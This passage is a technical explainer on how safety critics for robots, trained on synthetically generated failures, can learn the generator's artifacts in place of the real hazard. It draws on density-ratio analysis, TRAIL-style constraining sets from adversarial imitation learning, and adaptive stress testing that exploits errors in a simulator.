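# How safety critics trained on synthetic failures can learn the generator instead of the hazard

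## Safety critics and the failures made to train them

A safety critic is a learned function that estimates how likely a robot, vehicle or other controlled system is to fail, given its present situation and the action it is about to take. Engineers use critics to block dangerous actions before the machine carries them out. A critic needs examples of failure, but real failures are rare and expensive and sometimes cause injuries, so researchers often manufacture them in simulators or by altering recordings of successful runs. A failure example that does not come from the deployed system is a synthetic failure, and whatever produced it (a program, a learned model or a person) is its generator. Synthetic failures can differ from real ones in ways unrelated to danger, and a critic can learn those differences instead of the danger.

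### From failure labels to a safety critic

Safety critics come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and observing the consequences. At each time step, the system is in a state s, which for a walking robot might consist of its joint angles and body speed. It takes an action a, such as a set of motor commands, and the world moves to a new state s′. The policy, π, is the rule for picking actions, and it gives each action available in a state a probability. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end. Designers mark certain states as failures (a robot has fallen, or a robotic hand has dropped a cube), and an episode usually stops when it reaches one.

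Recognising a fall once it has happened is easy. The harder matter is to recognise, some steps earlier, that a fall is coming. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, approached this with what they call a safety Q-function, which satisfies the following recursion:

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[ Q(s′, a′) ]

Here I(s) is the failure indicator, which is 1 if s is a failure state and 0 otherwise, and γ is the safety discount, a number between 0 and 1. E is the average over the next state s′, drawn from the states that can follow action a in state s, and the next action a′, drawn from the policy's choices in s′. In a failure state the second term is zero, so Q equals 1. In any other state the first term is zero, so Q is γ times its average value one step later. Since an episode ends at its first failure, Q is a discounted probability of future failure under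 the policy π.

The function is a neural network. For each recorded step, training moves the network's output for (s, a) towards the right-hand side of the recursion, which it computes with a delayed copy of the same network. This form of dynamic programming carries the failure signal backwards, so the state just before a fall acquires a high value, then the state before that one. A detector, which is a supervised classifier that labels a single input as faulty or sound, does not pass values backwards or estimate the future.

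The discount determines how far ahead the critic can warn of a failure. Srinivasan and colleagues used 0.7 as their default. At that value, a fall certain to happen in six steps scores 0.7⁶, or about 0.12, and one certain to happen in seven scores about 0.08. The score therefore depends on both how probable a failure is and how soon it will happen.

To act on the estimate, the designer sets a threshold ε, and the policy may choose only actions with Q(s, a) at or below it. With the default ε of 0.1, the rule blocks an action that is certain to lead to a fall in six steps but allows one that is certain to lead to a fall in seven. In practice, the system draws a batch of candidate actions and discards those above the threshold, or takes the least risky candidate if all are above it. In one simulated task, the agent had to reach a goal beyond two lava pits while noise disturbed its movements.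 It took the long way round at a threshold of 0.05 and went straight between the pits at 0.2. In another task, a simulated four-legged robot had to learn to walk faster than before. It fell in around 5 percent of episodes during learning with the critic, and about three times as often without it.

Some later critics return a signed margin instead of a probability. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025), a negative value marks a state from which the robot will fail whatever it does. Training again works backwards from states labeled as failures.

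In both versions, the critic learns about danger only from the failure labels and the recorded transitions between states. Srinivasan and colleagues prove a safety guarantee for their method, but the proof assumes that the training data cover every state and action the system will later encounter. A generator of synthetic failures supplies the labels, the transitions, or both, and the guarantee provides no assurance if those labels or transitions describe events that the real system never encounters.

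### Why real failures are scarce, and what replaces them

As a system improves, it fails less often, so its own record contains fewer failures to learn from. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stand, using fewer than 300,000 episodes. The finished agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester would have needed more episodes than were used in training to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one fall. They also calculate that a carmaker who wants a crash probability below one in 100 million per mile would need at least 100 million miles of test driving to be reasonably confident of having achieved it.

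Failures on hardware also do damage. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* that a running quadruped that falls may be unable to try again. An agent that learns online from only a failure signal has to fail at least a few times. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) adds that collecting a representative set of dangerous situations may endanger people. Existing recordings help little because most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations.

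One substitute is an adversary, an optimizer that chooses disturbances to make the system fail in a simulator that engineers have written by hand. A disturbance is any outside influence, such as a push, sensor noise or another agent's move. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, trained a four-legged robot for a touchdown game this way. They supplied a physics simulator, the opponent's possible actions, and a formula for the robot's safety margin based on its distances to the ground, the field boundary and the opponent. Training produced episodes in which the opponent drove the robot towards failure, and the formula labelled any margin below zero a failure. The critic, the adversary and a fallback policy trained together, so the supply of failures changed as the robot improved. In such training the optimizer learns which disturbance to pick, but *Modeling Latent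 Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) observes that the designer prescribes the set it picks from.

Failures from this source can be good enough for real use. Wu and colleagues tested their robot against a human opponent whose strategies had not occurred in training, and the robot stayed safe in eight of ten trials as attacker and nine of ten as defender. The sample is small, and the trials tested the critic only together with a task policy that had learned to work with it.

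A second kind of generator is a world model, a neural network that predicts what follows an action, often in a compressed "latent" space rather than in images. It suits events that nobody knows how to simulate well. Nakamura and colleagues wanted a robot arm to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. They recorded 1,300 real trajectories: 1,000 of random motion, 150 of clean grasps and 150 in which the operator spilled the sweets. People labelled the visible spills by hand, and a classifier learned from those labels. The world model then generated imagined continuations, and the classifier labelled them. A safety critic and a fallback policy, which together form a latent safety filter, learned from these labelled continuations. The critic's training labels therefore depended on both the world model and the classifier, and either could be wrong.

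Other researchers create failures by altering successes. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) took scripted successful trajectories in a simulator and altered one step, so that the gripper failed to close, closed in slightly the wrong place, or handled the wrong object. For recordings of real robots, they kept the motion and changed the accompanying instruction, or replaced the final image with the first one to show a lack of progress. The output was a set of before-and-after images with a task description. Nobody had to judge these examples one by one, because the edit determined the label.

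That convenience depends on the edit having its intended effect, which *FailureGen* (Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala, 2026) checks. The edit transplants the motion from a recorded failure into the opening scene of a successful run, and a world model generates video of what follows. Vision-capable language models then label the events in the video, and human reviewers check the clips. Of 75 failure clips selected for an industrial task, 69 showed the intended failure and six showed a different one, so labelling every clip with its intended failure would have mislabelled those six.

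People and language models can also write faults directly. Pacaud and colleagues created faulty plans by having a language model change a single object or target location in a correct plan, and by using simple rules to swap, delete or insert steps. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (Odinokov and Yavorskiy, 2026) proposes starting from a written list of hazard scenarios, injecting each fault into a detailed simulation of the workplace, and labeling the results with software, but it reports no experiments. Its example is a humanoid robot in a kindergarten that must set objects down at least 10 cm from the edge of a table. A can 9 cm from the edge is labeled "edge violation" whether or not anything could knock it off, so the label records a broken rule and only indirectly a danger.

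The last source of failures is the agent's own training history. Uesato and colleagues kept the logs from training their agents, including early versions that failed often. Each entry recorded the starting condition, the stage of training, and the outcome scored by the simulator, where failure meant a fall for the humanoid or a collision with a wall for the simulated car. They used these logs to train a predictor of failure for the finished agent. The predictor picks the starting conditions most worth testing rather than blocking actions. In the median case, it found a failure with 198 times fewer episodes than random testing for the car and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid.

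The method assumes that weak agents fail in ways related to how the strong agent fails. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a failure probability that splits into two factors, one for how hard the situation is and one for how weak the agent is. If the probability splits this way, a model can learn the first factor from the weak agents' failures, and an error in the second doesn't change the ranking of situations. Such an error matters more for a safety critic, because its threshold applies to the predicted probability itself. Srinivasan and colleagues encountered this problem when their data included reckless early policies, which can make even a cautious action look unsafe because reckless actions follow it in the record. They therefore trained the critic mostly on recent behaviour that the critic itself had constrained.

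### Hazards, artifacts and two kinds of error

Here, a hazard is the feature of the world that causes real failures. An artifact is a feature of synthetic examples that comes from how they were made and is absent from real failures or unrelated to them. If a robot arm is told to open a drawer, the hazard might be a grip a centimetre to the side of the handle, so that the fingers close on air. In one edit, Pacaud and colleagues copy the first image over the last. The last image then correctly shows the drawer still shut, but it also matches the first pixel for pixel. That match is an artifact, because in a real attempt the arm moves, the light shifts a little and the camera adds its own noise.

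A detector could label every example of this type correctly by checking whether the two images match, without recognizing drawers or handles. The match would then be a shortcut feature, one that predicts the label in training but not in deployment. The training objective does not favor the hazard over the match, since a classifier in effect learns how much more common a feature is among the failures than among the successes, and an exact match is far more common among the failures. There is no evidence that Guardian, the detector that Pacaud and colleagues trained, learned this shortcut. Its accuracy in judging executed actions on three real-world benchmarks ranged from 0.77 to 0.86, which it could hardly have reached by comparing pixels. In a safety critic, the recursion would spread the error, because an artifact that raises the value of one state also raises the value of the states that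 lead to it.

A detector that relies on an artifact can make two kinds of error. It can miss a hazard, as when the robot's fingers close beside the handle, the arm withdraws, and the detector reports a success because the images differ. It can also raise a false alarm on a safe state. If a robot is told to keep a tray still, success leaves two nearly identical images, and the detector reports a failure. Missed hazards show up as accidents, but false alarms are harder to notice once a critic controls the robot, because the robot never takes the blocked action and so never shows that it was harmless.

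Adjusting the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, sometimes by much more. Nakamura and colleagues trained a Srinivasan-type critic inside a world model for a simulated task of lifting a block without toppling its neighbours. When they lowered the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05, the share of runs with a toppled block fell only from 28 to 22 percent, while the share that ended with the task undone rose from 4 to 70 percent. Bharadhwaj and colleagues deliberately favour false alarms, using a critic that overestimates the probability of failure so that the agent explores cautiously.

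A single accuracy figure hides all this, and even a miss rate can mislead. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) reports both the share of unsafe actions that a filter accepts and the share of safe actions that it refuses. The study compared three filters for a ball steered through a simulated maze containing a movable block, with each threshold set so that the filter accepted about 2 percent of unsafe actions. At those thresholds, the best filter refused 16 percent of safe actions and the other two refused 30 and 32 percent. One of the weaker filters used an internal representation that had lost the block altogether. It still met the 2 percent target overall, but it accepted 15 percent of the actions that were unsafe because of the block. That filter failed because it lacked information, not because it had learned an artifact,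 but a critic that has learned an artifact could also have a low overall miss rate while missing most cases of one kind of hazard.

Training on synthetic failures can also reduce both missed failures and false alarms. Santhosh and colleagues tested their detectors on a separate session of real recordings. The best detector trained only on real data caught 28 of 36 failures and raised false alarms in 5 of 41 clean episodes. With the generated clips added to the training set, the detector caught 33 failures and raised no false alarms. These counts are small and come from one industrial task. A filter had also removed visibly defective clips, about a tenth of what the generator produced for that task.

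## Why a critic can learn where data came from instead of what is dangerous

Santhosh and colleagues benefited from adding generated clips to a training set that already contained real failures. Many projects have no real failures. Their safe examples are recordings of the working system and all their failures come from a generator, so the failures are exactly the synthetic examples. A classifier can then reach a very low error by telling recordings from generated data, and how much it learns about danger depends on how noticeable the generator's traces are.

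### What the ideal classifier computes

The simplest case is a classifier that scores one state at a time, before any values pass backwards through the recursion. Write x for everything the classifier receives about the state, and D(x) for its output, a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the probability of failure. Let p_F(x) be the density of x among the training failures, which measures how common that input is there, and let p_S(x) be its density among the safe examples. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which charges −log D(x) for each failure and −log(1 − D(x)) for each safe example. If the two classes are equally large, an input x contributes to the total loss in proportion to

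−p_F(x) · log D(x) − p_S(x) · log(1 − D(x))

A classifier of unlimited flexibility can set D(x) separately at every x, so the best one minimises this expression point by point. The derivative with respect to D(x) is zero when p_F(x)/D(x) equals p_S(x)/(1 − D(x)), which gives

D(x) / (1 − D(x)) = p_F(x) / p_S(x)

The left side is the odds of failure, and the right side is the ratio of the two densities. This argument is standard for generative adversarial networks, where a discriminator learns to separate real data from a generator's output. *Distribution Matching Distillation for Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses it in the same form. *Training Unbiased Diffusion Models From Biased Dataset* (2024) gives the version for classes of unequal size, in which the ratio of class sizes multiplies the odds at every x by the same constant. Rebalancing the classes therefore doesn't change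 the order of the scores.

Now let every failure be synthetic and every safe example real. The ratio splits into two factors:

p_synthetic failure / p_real safe = (p_real failure / p_real safe) × (p_synthetic failure / p_real failure)

The first factor compares real failures with real safe states, which is what the critic should learn. The second measures only how the generator's synthetic failures differ from real ones. Training fits the critic to the product of the two, and without real failures in the data, the critic can't separate them. It therefore treats any sign that an example is synthetic as evidence of danger.

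More data of the same kind does not help, because the formula already assumes unlimited data, and extra examples only bring the network closer to the product. A held-out test set with the same composition does not reveal the problem either, since the source predicts the label there just as well. The formula also applies only where there are data. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on generative adversarial networks assumes that both densities are above zero everywhere, because otherwise some points would never appear in training and the network's output there would be undefined. The output is undefined in the same way for a real failure that resembles neither the synthetic failures nor the safe recordings.

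### A worked example

Suppose the classifier receives two yes-or-no features. The first is a hazard, present in 90 percent of failures and 10 percent of safe states. The second is an artifact, present in 99 percent of synthetic failures and 1 percent of real states of either kind. Within each class the features are independent, and the classes are equally large. The ideal classifier then gives these scores:

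| State | Share of synthetic failures | Share of real safe states | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard and artifact | 89.1% | 0.1% | 0.999 |
| Hazard only | 0.9% | 9.9% | 0.083 |
| Artifact only | 9.9% | 0.9% | 0.917 |
| Neither | 0.1% | 89.1% | 0.001 |

The hazard multiplies the odds of failure by 9, but the absence of the artifact divides them by 99. A real failure that shows the hazard but lacks the artifact therefore gets odds of 1 to 11, or a score of 1/12 (about 0.08). At the threshold of 0.1 that Srinivasan and colleagues used by default, the critic would allow the action. A critic that ignored the artifact would score the same state 0.9 and block the action.

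With a cutoff of 0.5, the classifier's decision follows the artifact in all four rows, regardless of the hazard. Its training accuracy is 99 percent, compared with 90 percent for a critic that uses only the hazard, so training favors the artifact-based classifier. But only 1 percent of real failures carry the artifact, so that classifier catches 1 percent of them, while the hazard-based critic catches 90 percent. On a balanced set of real examples, the artifact-based classifier would be right only half the time.

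An obvious repair is to mix the sources. Let f be the synthetic share of the failures and s the synthetic share of the safe examples, and assume that the generator marks both kinds equally often. The artifact is then missing from a fraction 0.99 − 0.98f of the failures and 0.99 − 0.98s of the safe examples, so a state with the hazard and no artifact has odds of

9 × (0.99 − 0.98f) / (0.99 − 0.98s)

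| Failures | Safe examples | Score of a real failure with the hazard and no artifact |
|---|---|---|
| All synthetic | All real | 0.08 |
| All synthetic | Half synthetic | 0.15 |
| 10% real | All real | 0.50 |
| 10% real | Half synthetic | 0.66 |
| 10% real | 10% real | 0.90 |
| All synthetic | All synthetic | 0.90 |

Making half the safe data synthetic does little to restore the score, because it only cuts the share of safe examples without the artifact from 99 to 50 percent. Replacing a tenth of the failures with real ones raises the share of failures without the artifact from 1 to 10.8 percent, nearly elevenfold. The score returns to 0.9 when both classes have the same mixture of real and synthetic data, whatever that mixture is. If a tenth of the failures are real and every safe example is synthetic, the score overshoots to 0.99, because the artifact's absence now counts as evidence of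 danger.

### Source must be independent of label

The last two rows of the table are instances of a general condition. Suppose the artifact depends only on the source of an example, and the hazard only on its label. For any value a of the artifact feature,

P(a | failure) − P(a | safe) = (f − s) × [P(a | synthetic) − P(a | real)]

If the left side is zero for every a, the artifact drops out of the density ratio and using it does not improve the classifier. This happens when the generator leaves no mark, which makes the second bracket zero, or when the shares f and s are equal. If the shares are equal, source is independent of label, so knowing where an example came from gives no information about its label.

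A team without real failures has f = 1, so it can meet the condition only with s = 1, which means training the classifier without its real recordings. The classifier then learns what is dangerous entirely from generated data and has to apply it to real inputs, which it has never seen. This does no harm in the worked example because the hazard is equally frequent in synthetic and real data, but an actual generator doesn't guarantee that.

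The condition also assumes that the generator leaves the same traces in its safe examples as in its failures. In Pacaud and colleagues' edited drawer example, the exact image match appeared only in failures. Adding synthetic successes made by another method would equalise the shares of synthetic data in successes and failures, but the match would remain just as informative. The copied image would have to appear in successes too, for instance with an instruction to leave the drawer closed.

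Even when each class has the same share of synthetic data overall, the shares can differ within a particular setting. In *From Fake to Real*, Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023) studied image classifiers that rely on backgrounds, such as one that recognises waterbirds by the water because most of the real waterbirds in its training data are on water. A common remedy is to add generated pictures of the rare combinations, here landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. Background alone then no longer predicts the class, but background and source together do, because a generated picture with water in it is usually of a landbird. Qraitem and colleagues prove that adding synthetic images can never remove this dependence, because the real images keep their original imbalance.

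The experiment used photographs of dogs and birds, and measured accuracy on the combination of class and background where the model did worst. Training on the real images alone gave 31 percent, and filling the gaps with generated images gave 60 percent. The proposed method reached 73 percent by training first on a balanced synthetic set and then on the real images, so that every example within a stage had the same source and source could not predict the label. The second stage is a problem for a safety critic if the real data contain no failures, because every label in that stage is then "safe".

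Experiments in text classification suggest that removing the link between source and label matters more than the choice of algorithm. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) built training sets from two sources, such as clinical notes from two sites, with positive labels about four times as common in one source as in the other, and tested on data with the imbalance reversed. Over three tasks, worst-group accuracy averaged 0.57 with ordinary training. Discarding examples until source and label were independent raised it to 0.65, even though this left less training data. Fifteen more elaborate methods, many designed to make a model ignore the source, averaged between 0.56 and 0.62.

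Ordinary training did not close the gap even when the reversed test data was used to choose the best stopping point. Accuracy on data like the training set also poorly predicted accuracy under reversal. A critic trained without real failures faces a much more severe imbalance than four to one. Discarding examples cannot help in that case, because it would mean discarding one source completely.

### What the recursion does to a wrong label

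Some safety critics take their failure labels from a learned classifier, as the latent safety filter of Nakamura and colleagues does. Suppose such a classifier supplies the failure indicator in the safety recursion, and a real episode ends in a failure that it scores at 1/12. Let each of the three preceding states have a label of zero and lead with certainty to the next. With a discount of 0.9, the three backups give

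1/12 = 0.083 → 0.075 → 0.068 → 0.061

A label of 0.9 would give 0.81, 0.73 and 0.66 at the same states. Each backup multiplies both sequences by the same discount, so the critic's error stays at a factor of 10.8 no matter how many steps back the values are propagated. With a threshold of 0.1, a critic trained on the correct label of 1 would begin to block actions 21 steps before the failure, while one trained on a label of 1/12 would never block any.

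False alarms spread to earlier states in the same way. The critic gives a safe real state that happens to contain the artifact a score of 11/12, and it still gives the state three steps earlier a value of 0.67.

### A demonstration from robot imitation

*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) examines a closely related fault in robots that learn by imitation. It starts from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a discriminator D receives camera images from an expert's demonstrations and from the robot's own attempts, and learns to output a high value for the expert's. The robot's reward is −log(1 − D), which is higher when the discriminator classifies the robot's images as the expert's. GAIL deliberately labels the images by source, and the designer hopes that the discriminator will tell the expert from the robot by how well each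 performs the task.

That hope weakens as training succeeds. The discriminator's odds are again a ratio of densities, which in a simple case splits into one factor for task-relevant features and another for irrelevant ones. As the robot's behaviour approaches the expert's, the first factor approaches 1, but any difference in lighting or in the objects on the table stays as large as before. The discriminator therefore relies more and more on irrelevant features, and the reward no longer tracks progress. By the same reasoning, a safety critic should be most likely to learn the generator's artifacts instead of the hazard when the synthetic failures closely resemble safe operation, because the hazard then contributes little to the ratio while the artifacts contribute as much as before.

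TRAIL, the remedy proposed by Żołna and colleagues, uses two constraining sets, one of expert images and one of robot images, chosen so that they differ only in irrelevant features. One way to collect them is to run a random policy in both the expert's setting and the robot's. An easier way is to take the first ten frames of every episode, before the expert or the robot has done anything useful. If the discriminator can separate the sets, it must be using something other than skill.

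For a batch of expert images s_E and robot images s_A, ordinary GAIL maximises

G(s_E, s_A) = Σ [ log D(s_E) + log(1 − D(s_A)) ]

TRAIL draws a second batch, ŝ_E and ŝ_A, from the constraining sets and maximises

G(s_E, s_A) − 1[accuracy ≥ ½] · G(ŝ_E, ŝ_A)

Accuracy is the discriminator's average success rate on the two constraining batches, and the bracket equals 1 when accuracy is at least one half and 0 otherwise. While the discriminator does no worse than chance on these images, the second term reverses the usual loss and pushes the discriminator to unlearn whatever it is using to classify them. Once accuracy falls below one half, the term becomes zero, which keeps the discriminator from learning the same association in reverse.

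Żołna and colleagues tested this on simulated robot arms, with 100 human demonstrations for each task. An episode lasted 200 steps, and the robot earned one point for every step on which the task was complete. They compared TRAIL with a strengthened version of GAIL that differed only in lacking the constraining sets. Both methods ended an attempt early once the discriminator's score had stayed high. This kept successful behaviour rare in the robot's own data, so success still distinguished the expert's data from the robot's.

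In one experiment, the gripper in the expert's images was changed from light to dark, to imitate wear that changes how a real robot looks after the demonstrations. The strengthened GAIL became worse at lifting a block. TRAIL still solved the task and scored higher than the human demonstrators.

In another, the expert and the robot looked identical, but two extra blocks lay on the table. They had no part in the task, which was to lift the red one. The best average score in the first twelve hours of training, out of a possible 200, changed as follows:

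| Task | Strengthened GAIL | TRAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Lift the red block | about 165 | about 155 |
| Lift it with two extra blocks present | about 30 | about 180 |

The GAIL discriminator had memorised where the blocks lay at the start of each of the 100 demonstrations. Two checks support that explanation. The strengthened GAIL did much better when the robot's training episodes began from the demonstrations' own block positions, which meant the positions no longer revealed whether an episode came from the robot or a demonstration. When the researchers collected 25 new demonstrations, its discriminator scored the old ones near 1 and the new ones below 0.5, as though the robot had made them, while TRAIL's discriminator scored both groups alike.

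Another test simulated a discriminator that uses an irrelevant difference to separate expert frames from robot frames perfectly, giving a reward of 1 for every expert frame and 0 for every robot frame. Robots trained on this reward earned about half of TRAIL's score at plain lifting and less than 5 points with the extra blocks. The discriminator was nearly useless as a guide to the task even though it classified every frame correctly. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) likewise lists perfect discrimination among the causes of poor performance in adversarial imitation.

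### Why generic regularization fails

Regularization, the usual remedy for a network that memorises its training data, is not enough to stop the discriminator from relying on the extra blocks. It limits the network's flexibility or distorts its inputs so that the network cannot depend on small details. But to reward progress, the discriminator has to detect the position of the red block in the image, and a network that can do so can also detect the positions of the other two. No general limit on flexibility removes the second ability while keeping the first. Żołna and colleagues add that an irrelevant feature is often easier to learn, in which case a strong limit leaves the network with the wrong feature.

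Their experiments mostly support this. All the compared methods already used random changes of brightness, contrast and saturation, along with cropping, rotation and noise, but the strengthened GAIL still failed when the gripper changed colour or when the extra blocks appeared. Spectral normalization, which limits how sharply a network's output can change with its input, helped slightly, but GAIL still failed with the extra blocks.

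TRAIL's constraining sets worked as an addition to regularization but could not replace it. Without the image distortions, TRAIL's score with the extra blocks fell from about 180 to about 10. A crude restriction can evidently also make an irrelevant pattern harder to find. With the extra blocks, a discriminator that used fixed random image features and early stopping did better than direct copying of the expert's actions, though clearly worse than TRAIL.

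In a much larger study, *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents and found that standard regularizers such as dropout often did as well as those designed for adversarial training. Easier tasks required no explicit regularization. The researchers had not added an irrelevant difference between expert and agent, so they did not test the case in which GAIL failed. They also found that design choices ranked differently with human demonstrations than with demonstrations from a trained agent. Comparing safety critics only on synthetic failures carries a similar risk of picking the wrong one.

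### Later work

An offline version of the method is closer to a safety critic, because it uses the classifier's output to train a value function. In *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier to separate demonstrations from stored robot episodes of unknown quality, then used its output as the reward for training a critic by dynamic programming. Constraining sets gave mixed results. With them, the method scored 224 on a sliding task, against 173 with generic regularization alone, but on stacking a banana it scored 178 against 232.

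The version that did best overall used positive-unlabeled learning, which treats the stored episodes as a mixture of good and bad instead of labeling them all bad. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (2019) had proposed this for imitation because an improving robot produces more and more successes that the discriminator wrongly counts as failures. Generated failures are mislabeled in the same way when some of them would not fail in reality.

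Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly restricts the information the discriminator receives. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (Ramazzina, Giammarino and colleagues, 2025) replaces each video frame with a map of the pixels whose brightness has changed by more than a set amount, which removes most information about colour and steady lighting. In a simulated task where the expert's whole scene differed in appearance, its robot scored 898, compared with 203 for the earlier method from *Visually Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning from Videos with Contrastive Learning* (2024). In a door-opening task under altered light, however, the earlier method did better, by 150 to 111. The newer approach suits a change of gripper colour, but it would probably not have helped with the extra blocks, because it deliberately preserves the outlines of stationary objects, which show where those objects are.

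*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) takes the restriction further by training a language model on expert responses with a discriminator that receives only features a practitioner has picked. The practitioner then has to know which features matter, whereas constraining sets require only examples in which nothing relevant differs.

The original problem persists. *KlaskTron-IL* (Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, 2026) applied GAIL to a simulated robot that plays a tabletop game with magnetic pegs. The expert's commands never exceeded 0.2 metres per second, but the learning agent could command up to 1.0 and did so on 99.65 percent of steps, and it played poorly. Sohm and colleagues suggest that the discriminator may have told the agent from the expert by the size of the command alone, but they leave the cause open. The discriminator's accuracy during training was only 55 to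 60 percent, which counts against a simple version of that explanation because the difference in command size would seem to allow much higher accuracy.

### What could serve as constraining sets for a safety critic

None of these experiments trained a safety critic, so what follows is an inference from them. The sets would need to contain real and synthetic states that are equally dangerous and differ only in their source. A critic that scored the real and synthetic states differently would be responding to the source, and the reversed loss could train it to stop doing so.

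The nearest equivalent of TRAIL's early frames is the opening frames of each synthetic failure, before the push, fault or edit, paired with the opening frames of real runs. This works only if both sets of frames are equally risky. A generator that searches for failures often starts from a dangerous position, such as a robot already leaning or a car already too close. Constraining sets built from those frames would teach the critic to ignore the lean or the distance, which are the hazards it is meant to detect.

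A safer choice may be to pass real safe recordings through the generator without adding a failure. A simulator could replay a safe run, or a world model could reconstruct one, and the designer could pair each copy with its original. Any difference between the two comes from the generator. These pairs would reveal marks found throughout the generator's output, such as unnatural textures and missing sensor noise, but not marks that only the failure edit leaves, such as the copied drawer image. To reveal those, the designer would need to apply the same edit to examples where the outcome is still safe.

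Labeling the deployed robot's own states avoids the pairing problem. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019), a person judged whether the robot's current state counted as success, 25 to 75 times in each training run. These were the states that the robot's classifier rated most likely to be successes, where a mistaken reward would do harm. The examples labeled as successes and those labeled as failures therefore came from the same robot and camera. A person could similarly label real states that a safety critic rates as safe, but the critic would learn about missed hazards only if some of those states were dangerous, and each dangerous state would expose the robot to the failure that synthetic data were meant to avoid.

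Even with well-matched sets, the critic may learn to ignore useful evidence of hazards. Tan and colleagues caution that in text it may be impossible to separate the features that indicate the label from those that indicate the source. Physical contact could pose the same difficulty for robots. If a simulator's errors are largest where bodies touch, and failures usually involve contact, a critic that has learned to ignore those errors may also miss some of the evidence of a collision.

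## Adversaries that exploit errors in a hand-built simulator

A simulator's inaccuracies can leave traces in all its output, and an adversary adds a further problem because it searches for failures. When an inaccuracy makes some failure easy to produce, the adversary tends to find it, which adds a failure to the training set that would never happen in the real system.

### Why the search favours simulator errors

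*Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) studies a simulated car that approaches a crosswalk at 11.2 metres per second while an adversary controls the pedestrian. If the simulator updates every half second, the car travels 5.6 metres between updates and may hit a pedestrian who speeds up just after an update, before its software can react. With ten updates a second, the car travels only 1.1 metres between updates. An adversary could therefore cause a collision by exploiting the update interval, without exposing any weakness in the car's software. That collision would be a spurious failure, which occurs in the simulator but would not occur in the real system.

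An optimizer can also make spurious failures far more common in the training data than they are in the simulator. Suppose a simulator contains fifty different genuine failures, each caused by a sequence of disturbances with a probability of one in a million, and one spurious failure, caused by a sequence with a probability of two in a million. With enough random testing, 50 in 52 of the failures found, or 96 percent, would be genuine. A search for the most likely failure would return the spurious one every time. A safety critic trained on the search results would learn to raise alarms in the states that lead to the simulator's error and would learn nothing about the fifty real hazards.

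### The adaptive stress testing reward

Adaptive stress testing (AST) is a search of this kind. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes its aim as finding the most likely path from a starting state to a failure. Engineers have applied it to aircraft collision avoidance and self-driving cars. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes the loop. At each time step, the adversary picks a disturbance, such as the pedestrian's acceleration or an error in a sensor reading. The simulator applies it, lets the system under test respond, and moves to the next state. It then returns the likelihood of the disturbance and whether a failure has occurred. A reward function converts these two outputs into a reward, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the adversary to increase the total reward over the episode.

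Write s for the state, a for the disturbance and T for the horizon, which is the greatest number of steps allowed. Koren and colleagues give the reward at step t as follows:

R = 0, if s is a failure state

R = log P(a | s), if s is not a failure state and t < T

R = −∞, if s is not a failure state and t ≥ T

The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so disturbances can only lower the adversary's total, and less likely ones lower it more. Adding the logarithms is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so the adversary with the highest total has found the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. The infinite penalty on episodes that do not end in failure ranks them below all those that do.

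An infinite penalty gives a learning algorithm no information about which safe episodes came closest to failing, so practical versions use a finite one. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) uses a constant penalty with an optional term that distinguishes between episodes without a failure. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), the standard penalty is the distance by which the episode missed a failure. This information also comes from simulated states, so an error that brings a car and a pedestrian too close together will attract the search before it has produced a collision.

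The reward has a gap that better tuning cannot close: the term log P(a | s) scores the disturbance but not the simulator's response to it. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) defines the objective as the probability of a trajectory "in simulator S", where each new state is a function of the previous state and the disturbance. The simulator's response therefore counts as certain. The probability that matters for safety has two factors:

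P(the disturbances occur) × P(the real world then responds as the simulator did)

AST maximises only the first factor. In the example above, the spurious failure scores log(0.000002), or −13.1, and each genuine one scores −13.8, so AST chooses the spurious one. If the real world would reproduce the simulator's response only once in a thousand times, including the second factor would add log(0.001), or −6.9, and bring the spurious failure's score to −20.0, below all fifty genuine ones. A more accurate model of how pedestrians walk would not fix this problem, because an ordinary step can trigger the error.

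### Replaying failures in a finer simulator

One way to test the simulator's response is to compare it with a more detailed simulator's. Koren and colleagues first run AST in a coarse simulator, where each step takes little compute, and treat each failure as a candidate. They then use the backward algorithm, which trains a policy from a single demonstration, to look for a similar failure in the more detailed simulator.

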